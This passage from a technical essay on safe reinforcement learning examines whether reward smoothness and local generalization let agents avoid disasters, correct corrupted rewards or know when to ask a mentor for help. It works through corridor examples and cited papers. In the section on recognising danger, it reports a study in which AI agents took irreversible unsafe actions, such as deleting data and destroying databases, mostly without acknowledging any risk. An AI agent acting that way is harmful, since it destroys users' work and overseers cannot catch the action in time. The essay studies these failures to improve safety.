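If the disaster is on the agent's route, even an agent that never experiments comes to harm. Suppose a wall replaces the ledge, and a fire in cell 5 gives that cell a true reward of −100. The agent's best option from cell 1 is to stop in cell 4, which is worth about 3.4. The method marks cell 5 as corrupt and changes its reward to 0.5. The agent then walks through the fire to cell 10, expecting a total of 6.5 but getting about −59.

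As in the proof by Everitt and colleagues, the agent cannot distinguish the fire from a broken sensor that reports −100 in a harmless cell, because both produce the same observations. The method chooses between the two by assuming that the true reward is smooth, which means assuming that there is no fire.

The designer could allow for real disasters by scaling the distance differently. If one step counts as a distance of 101, the original corridor satisfies the smoothness assumption and the method leaves F alone. But it would also accept a false reward of 50 in cell 3.

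### Distrusting only good news

As a simple fix, the agent could use the lower of a marked state's observed reward and its replacement, which corrects only upward spikes. This rule isn't in the paper, but it would give the same results in both grids, where all false rewards were too high. In the corridor, F and the fire would keep their rewards of −100.

The rule makes the agent react to false alarms. If the fire in cell 5 is only a sensor fault, the agent still stops in cell 4 and gets 3.4 instead of 6.5. That is a loss of about 3, compared with about 63 for walking through a real fire. The rule also discards genuine rewards. If a goal has reward 1 and all other states have reward 0, the rule changes the goal's reward to −0.1, and the agent has no reason to go there.

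More seriously, the rule depends on the algorithm marking the right states, and the violation score is in effect a majority vote. Suppose a pit below the ledge contains 20 states, each with a true reward of −100. Each corridor cell then violates smoothness with 20 states, but each pit state violates it with only ten. The algorithm therefore marks all ten corridor cells as corrupt and lowers the reward of cell 10 to −100.1. The pit now looks slightly better than the corridor, so the agent jumps in. Distrusting only upward spikes doesn't help, because the corridor's true rewards look like upward spikes here.

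The agent could instead send suspect states to a person. Mancuso and colleagues suggest asking a supervisor for the true reward of a state, choosing the state whose answer would most improve a bound on the agent's regret. The bound depends on the gap between the highest and lowest rewards that smoothness allows in the states the agent visits. For F these are 1.1 and 0.9, a gap of only 0.2, so asking about F seems hardly worthwhile. A better ranking would use the difference between the observed reward and its replacement, which is 100.9 for F. One answer would then show whether F's observed reward is true, provided the person knows what lies below the ledge.

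### Smoothing learned reward models

Many AI systems now learn from a reward model, a neural network fitted to people's choices. Researchers working on these models have revived the idea that spikes are errors. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) proposes that an image reward model is least reliable where tiny changes to an image greatly change its score. *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) criticizes models that give different scores to equally good answers. It treats telling good answers from bad ones and recognizing equally good answers as separate abilities. Smoothing should help a model recognize equally good answers, but it could also make the model worse at telling good from bad.

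Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, measured this loss directly. For a language model, a text and the same text with one more token are one step apart. Nikulkov penalized the squared difference between the scores of such neighbouring texts. The table shows how often the reward model then picked the better of two answers, after reading all or half of each:

| Weight of the smoothness penalty | Whole answers | First halves |
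|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.6% | 53.4% |
| 0.1 | 92.4% | 61.1% |
| 3 | 91.5% | 82.1% |
| 10 | 87.3% | 76.7% |

A mild smoothness penalty barely reduced accuracy and made the scores of unfinished answers much more useful, while the strongest one clearly reduced accuracy. Nikulkov acknowledges that smoothness and accuracy can conflict at tokens that carry a lot of information, but real jumps can survive. Nikulkov's main model was trained with a mild smoothness penalty and a second penalty that ties each score to the final score. When an answer listed the Fibonacci numbers with a 10 in place of the 8, the model's score fell sharply at the mistake. Ideally, these penalties make each score the expected final score given the text so far, which can still jump when a token changes the likely outcome.

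But average accuracy is a poor measure of how well a model judges rare disasters. Suppose one comparison in 200 depends on a single disastrous step, and smoothing lowers a model's accuracy on these comparisons from perfect to chance. Its overall accuracy would fall by only 0.25 percentage points, about as much as it fell with Nikulkov's mild penalty.

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a related technique that makes reward models ignore irrelevant features. Accuracy dropped only at extreme settings, where the technique began to suppress the preferences too.

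The choice of distance matters as well as the strength of the smoothing. Li, Fu and Guo (2026), in *Representation-Aware Advantage Estimation*, had a language model write eight answers to each prompt and pulled the rewards of similar answers together, measuring similarity by the reward model's internal activations. On one benchmark, this raised the trained model's score from 51.5 to 57.8. When they shuffled the activations among the answers, so that dissimilar answers could count as similar, the model did worse than without smoothing. Even with the correct activations, smoothing reversed the order of about 6% of answer pairs. Some reversals may have fixed errors and others may have erased real differences, but we can't tell from the percentage how many did each.

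They also tried pulling all eight rewards towards their average. Strong smoothing of this kind lowered scores, which they attribute to weaker contrasts between answers. This explanation is doubtful because their training algorithm divides the rewards by their spread, which almost completely cancels a uniform shrinkage.

For physical tasks, a designer may have to decide in advance whether the reward is smooth. Koussios, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning*, compute rewards by scoring how well camera images match a written goal. One of their penalties pushes changes in reward to be proportional to changes in the state. They judged it suitable for only two of their four environments, those where a state's reward helps predict the rewards of nearby states. In one of these, where a car has to climb a hill, the penalty brought the learned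 reward closer to the true one, reducing a standard measure of the difference from 0.31 to 0.23. This is good evidence that smoothing helps when the true reward is smooth, but someone had to know beforehand that the reward was smooth.

Other results give only indirect evidence about lost distinctions. *TDRM* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) smoothed a model that scores the steps of mathematical reasoning, lowering its average local Lipschitz constant from 0.33 to 0.27. The smoother model picked correct answers more often in three of four comparisons and slightly less often in the other. *DexWAC* (2026) trained a reward model for robot hands on targets that rise gradually towards success instead of switching from 0 to 1. The model recognized more successful endings on all eight tasks, though other training settings also differed. The test didn't count false positives, so it can't show whether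 the model also scores an almost finished task as a success.

A more direct test would use pairs of answers that differ in one small but important detail. RM-Bench, a benchmark that *RightDiff* (2026) uses to evaluate reward models, inserts errors into answers to check for insensitivity to such details. For an agent near a ledge, the test would compare the last safe step with the fall.

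## Can smoothness tell an agent when to ask for help?

An agent that isn't sure whether an action is safe could ask a person, but people have limited time, so the agent needs a rule for when to ask. If safety changes gradually, a natural rule is for the agent to act alone in situations close to ones it knows are safe, and to stop or ask everywhere else.

### Exploring from a safe starting point

*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) studies an agent that has nobody to ask. The agent knows the deterministic transitions and starts in a set of states it knows to be safe. It doesn't know the safety function r, and it must never enter a state where r is below a threshold h. It can measure r only as it moves around, and the measurements are noisy.

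If r is Lipschitz with constant L, a measurement in one state is also evidence about its neighbours. Let l(s′) be a lower limit on r(s′) based on the measurements so far. Every state s with

l(s′) − L · d(s, s′) ≥ h

is then safe, even if the agent has never been there. For example, if a rover knows that its current spot scores at least 10, the threshold is 4 and L is 2 per metre, everything within 3 metres is safe. The rover can move to the edge of this area, measure again and certify more ground.

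The agent may enter a new state only if it can also get there in one step from a state already certified, and then return to the certified states through safe states alone. Turchetta and colleagues tested this on a map of Mars with a hill too steep for the rover to climb and a crater it couldn't leave. The simulated rover soon got stuck when it wasn't required to have a way back, and without the safety threshold it crossed the edge of the crater and attempted an unsafe move. With both, it explored over 80% of the area it could safely reach.

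The Mars test is only indirect evidence for the Lipschitz rule. The rover certified states as safe with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts values between measurements and gives each prediction an error margin. It used the Lipschitz constant only to choose where to measure next. Turchetta and colleagues also say the task is impossible without prior knowledge of the safety function, and they give the example of a function that jumps.

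The corridor shows which jumps the method can handle. Suppose the reward is the safety function, with a threshold of 0, and the agent knows that cells 1 to 9 are safe. If the designer wrongly assumes L = 0.1, F passes the safety test, but the agent still doesn't enter it because it couldn't return.

The fire in cell 5 is different because the agent can step into it and out again. An agent that knows cells 1 to 4 calculates that cell 5 has a reward of at least 0.3 and walks in. With the correct constant, which is over 100, it would never certify any new cell, even if there were no fire.

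Later work has mostly kept the assumption. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes with Time-Variant Safety* (Wachi, Kajino and Munawar, 2018) allows safety to change over time, as it does for a lunar rover that depends on sunlight, but assumes that it changes gradually in both time and space. A footnote excludes hazards that are either present or absent, such as cliffs and rocks, and hazards that appear suddenly between steps.

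Researchers also disagree about which measure of smoothness a designer could know in advance. Guarantees based on Gaussian processes usually need an upper bound on a function's RKHS norm, which measures how irregular the function is relative to the model. *PACSBO* (2024) notes that too high a bound makes the search overly cautious and too low a bound may make it unsafe. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) finds it unclear how to derive such a bound in practice and proposes a method that uses a Lipschitz constant instead. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) replies that the Lipschitz constant is also unknown and about as hard to estimate, and it estimates the RKHS norm from data.

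Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, replace the Gaussian process with a weighted average of nearby measurements, which is much faster to compute. They still assume known deterministic transitions, a safe starting set and a known Lipschitz constant. On a 40-by-40 map of Mars, their method explored in 0.79 seconds without entering an unsafe state, while an older method took 10.73 seconds and entered one. They also report 1,979 certified safe states, which can't be right because the map has only 1,600 cells. They used the same Lipschitz constant, 0.08, for Mars as for randomly generated grids, so they probably didn't derive it from the terrain.

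### Asking a mentor

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) gives the agent a mentor but no safe starting set. At each time step, the agent sees an input x, which describes its situation, and either chooses an action itself or asks the mentor for help. If it asks, the mentor shows what they would do in x, and the agent does that.

Each action has a payoff μ(x, y) between 0 and 1, which is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step if none has happened yet. The agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of its payoffs, which can be far lower than their average. For example, an agent with a payoff of 0.999 at every step has only a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe for 1,000 steps. The agent never observes the payoffs, because in real life people see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was.

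The agent's regret is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's chance on the same inputs. Plaut and colleagues want the total regret to approach zero as the number of steps T grows. They also want the number of questions to be sublinear in T, so the share of steps on which the agent asks approaches zero.

To learn anything about inputs it hasn't asked about, the agent relies on local generalization. If π(x) is the mentor's action in x, the assumption is that for all inputs x and x′

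| μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′)) | ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖.

Both payoffs on the left are for input x. The first is the payoff from following the mentor's advice for x, and the second is the payoff from following the mentor's advice for x′ instead. If payoffs are Lipschitz with constant L and the mentor is optimal, then this inequality holds with constant 2L, by the same argument that earlier bounded the loss from using one state's best action in another.

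Smoothness implies local generalization, but local generalization doesn't imply smoothness, so it is the weaker assumption. Suppose one place is much more dangerous than the place next to it, but the right action is the same in both. The payoff jumps between them, but an agent loses nothing by following advice about one place in the other.

### When a few questions are too few

Plaut and colleagues prove that, even with local generalization, no algorithm that asks a number of questions sublinear in T works in every case. As T grows, the worst-case regret of any such algorithm approaches 1, meaning that in the worst case the mentor is certain to avoid catastrophe and the agent is almost certain to cause one.

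The proof takes inputs that are random points between 0 and 1 and divides that range into many short sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe throughout, and the other is safe at the ends but slightly dangerous in the middle. Because both actions are safe at the ends, advice from one section contains no information about the next. The agent can't ask for help in most sections, so it has to guess there.

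A smooth payoff limits how much each mistake adds to the risk of catastrophe, but not how many mistakes the agent makes. With L = 1, a million steps and 10,000 sections, each mistake adds no more than one in 20,000 to the risk. An agent that asks for help 1,000 times leaves at least 9,000 sections without advice and guesses wrong in about half of them. It makes about 450,000 mistakes, and its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about one in 77,000.

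The positive theorem therefore adds a limit on how complicated the mentor can be. The agent must know a class of policies that contains the mentor's, and the class must be simple enough to learn in an ordinary setting without catastrophes. The class meets this second condition if it has finite VC dimension, a standard measure of how many patterns of answers a class can produce, and the inputs are not too concentrated in a few places. It also does so if it has finite Littlestone dimension, a stricter measure that allows for inputs chosen by an adversary.

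The algorithm has two parts:

- It keeps a weight for each candidate policy, asks the mentor at random moments, and lowers the weights of policies that got the answer wrong. It then proposes an action from a policy drawn according to these weights.
- Before taking the proposed action, it looks for the nearest earlier input where the mentor recommended that action. If even the nearest is too far away, it asks.

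The weights limit how many mistakes the agent makes, and the distance check limits how bad each one can be. If inputs have n dimensions, the regret over T time steps shrinks roughly like T^(−1/(2n+1)), while the number of questions the agent asks grows like T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)).

For one-dimensional inputs, Plaut and colleagues also give a simpler algorithm with explicit constants. It divides the line into short intervals, asks the mentor once in each, and splits an interval in half after using it many times. Suppose the inputs lie between 0 and 1, and the mentor's advice changes at only one point. Over a million steps with L = 1, the algorithm can keep regret below 0.004 with at most about 158,000 questions.

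Without local generalization, a simple mentor is not enough either. In the proof, the mentor takes one action inside one short interval and the other action everywhere else, and it is fatal for the agent to act differently from the mentor. If the agent takes a million steps and asks 1,000 questions, the interval can be one of about 31,600 of equal length. The agent then has at most about a 3% chance of asking in that interval, but it will pass through it about 32 times. The interval is like the narrow crack in the floor, except that here the agent could ask for help if it had any reason to.

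### How much does the agent have to know?

The agent doesn't need to know L or which features of its situation make up the input. Plaut and colleagues emphasize that local generalization only needs to hold for *some* set of features, as long as the agent can tell how far the present input is from earlier ones.

Suitable features always exist, so requiring them is a very weak requirement. We can take any description of the situation and add one feature per action, equal to 1 where the mentor would take that action and 0 elsewhere. Situations that call for different advice are then more than 1 apart, and payoffs never differ by more than 1, so local generalization holds with L = 1 for any mentor and any payoffs.

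But all the difficulty now lies in measuring distances in these features. An agent that can do that hardly needs a mentor, because it can propose an action and check whether any earlier input with the same advice is less than 1 away.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) give a medical example in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray probably carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk instead rises abruptly above 3 mm, they say, the two spots are not similar under a more nuanced description. That is true, but whoever writes the description has to know where the risk jumps. The distance is then built from the reward, which is the trivial solution from the start of the discussion.

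They acknowledge that their algorithm needs the equivalent of a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody knows how to build. Some evidence suggests that current agents are poor at recognizing danger by themselves. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports that AI agents took 97% of their unsafe actions without acknowledging any risk, and that 75% of these actions were irreversible. The most common were overwriting files, deleting data and destroying databases. A separate familiarity check might detect danger better than the agents' own remarks do, but it could still miss dangerous commands, because a command that deletes a database can look much like one that deletes a temporary file.

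The agent can run without knowing the constant L, but the bound on its regret is proportional to L, so a designer who wants to rely on the guarantee still needs to know it. In the one-dimensional example, the bound is 0.004 when L is 1 and 0.4 when L is 100. At 250 it is no longer informative.

### Heaven or Hell

So far the agent only had to avoid catastrophe, and it wasn't penalized if its earlier actions led to worse inputs. The 2025 paper extends the result to MDPs with irreversible transitions, where the agent must also earn reward and is never reset.

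It illustrates the difficulty with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". The agent has two actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and nothing indicates which is which. Without help, the agent can't try either action safely, and it can't learn anything by waiting.

Some definitions of regret miss this problem because they compare the agent only with what was still possible after its mistakes. An agent in Hell does perfectly well by that standard, since no action there is better than any other. Plaut and colleagues instead start the mentor and the agent in the same state and let each follow its own path. If the mentor goes to Heaven, an agent in Hell falls another unit of reward behind the mentor at every later step.

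Their proof is a chain of three reductions, each of which turns a solution of an easier problem into a solution of a harder one:

1. They start with an algorithm that sees the right answer after every step, and show that it still works if it sees the answer only at randomly chosen steps.
2. They add the rule of asking in unfamiliar states, which gives an algorithm that avoids catastrophe.
3. They prove that any algorithm that avoids catastrophe for every payoff function with local generalization also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor in an MDP.

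The result is a no-regret guarantee. The average regret per step approaches zero, as does the share of steps on which the agent asks for help. The conditions on the mentor's policy are the same as before, but local generalization now applies to transitions. In a state s, the mentor's action for s and its action for s′ must lead to nearly the same distribution of next states. Total variation measures the difference as the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of outcomes.

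The reward doesn't have to be smooth at all. For example, ignoring constants and logarithms, with n = 1, L = 1 and a million steps, the agent makes about 32 mistakes. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so it loses at most 32 in immediate reward. Each mistake also has at most a 0.001 chance of leading to a different next state than the mentor's action would, so the chance that any of them does is about 0.03. Even if the agent then loses all later reward, its average regret is only about 0.03.

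This allows the reward to have abrupt drops, but only if the harm is temporary. An agent can cause intense pain 32 times in a million steps and still satisfy the guarantee, because each occasion counts as a loss of at most one unit.

### The cost of dimension

In n dimensions, both the total regret and the number of questions grow roughly like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Dividing by T gives T^(−1/(2n+2)) for the averages. Again ignoring constants and logarithms, this gives:

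| Dimensions | Average regret after a million steps | Steps until the average falls to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 1 million |
| 10 | 0.53 | 10²² |
| 100 | 0.93 | 10²⁰² |

At one step per second, 10²² steps take about 300 trillion years. The agent has to cover the whole space with questions. Plaut and colleagues concede that the bounds are barely sublinear when n is large, and they suggest that the agent could do considerably better if it started with recorded examples.

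In 2012, Ortner and Ryabko found the same poor exponent for agents that can recover from every mistake, so irreversibility isn't its cause. Earlier results on mentors by Maillard and colleagues and by Kosoy don't depend on the dimension, but they assume finitely many states, and their regret grows in proportion to the number of states.

### Does advice from cell 9 carry over to cell 10?

A dynamics-only distance would be convenient for judging whether a state is familiar, because the agent could learn it without a reward. To test it in the corridor, suppose the mentor's policy is to move right until cell 10 and then stay. The agent asked for help in cell 9, was told to move right, and is now in cell 10.

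The two cells are one step apart, but the advice doesn't carry over. In cell 10, the mentor's action leaves the agent where it is, while the borrowed action leads to F. The two outcomes never coincide, so the total variation distance between them is 1, the maximum.

Local generalization nevertheless holds with L = 1, as it does over the step distance in every environment and for every mentor, because different states are at least one step apart and total variation is never more than 1. It is therefore as uninformative as the fact that every reward on finitely many states is Lipschitz. It also treats harmless and disastrous differences alike. If the mentor preferred to stop in cell 7, moving on to cell 8 would count as large a departure as falling off the ledge.

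The algorithm still keeps the agent safe here. Over a million steps in one dimension, it treats a state as familiar only if it is within 0.001 of one it already knows. No other cell is that close to cell 10, so the agent asks there and learns to stay. But it also has to ask in every other cell, and in an environment where no state repeats exactly, it would never stop asking.

Scaling down the distances doesn't solve this. If each step counts as 0.001, cell 9 is close enough to cell 10 for the agent to move right there without asking. The guarantee still holds because L is now 1,000, so the bound allows this mistake to be fatal.

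A better distance would separate cell 10 from cell 9 while keeping the harmless cells close together. The successor representation doesn't do this, since under the careful policy all neighbouring cells are equally far apart. One could add a feature that counts the irreversible actions in each state. It would be 0 in cells 1 to 9 and 1 in cell 10, so the agent could generalize freely along the corridor and would still ask at the ledge. Like the penalties for lost reachability, this feature needs no reward, but the agent has to know where the ledge leads before it steps off.

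*When to Ask for Help* has the agent learn from experience which states are irreversible, and ask for help once it has entered one. This works when a person can repair the damage, for example by picking up an object that a robot arm has pushed off a table. If nobody can get the agent out of F, asking after it has entered is too late.

Counting irreversible actions also doesn't help with harm that the agent can walk away from. The agent can step back out of the fire in cell 5, so the feature is 0 there too. The case of the person behind the door is even harder, because the smallest set of action features puts the occupied and empty doorways at distance zero from each other. If a mentor has once told the robot to push the door open when nobody was behind it, the robot will push it open on someone without asking.
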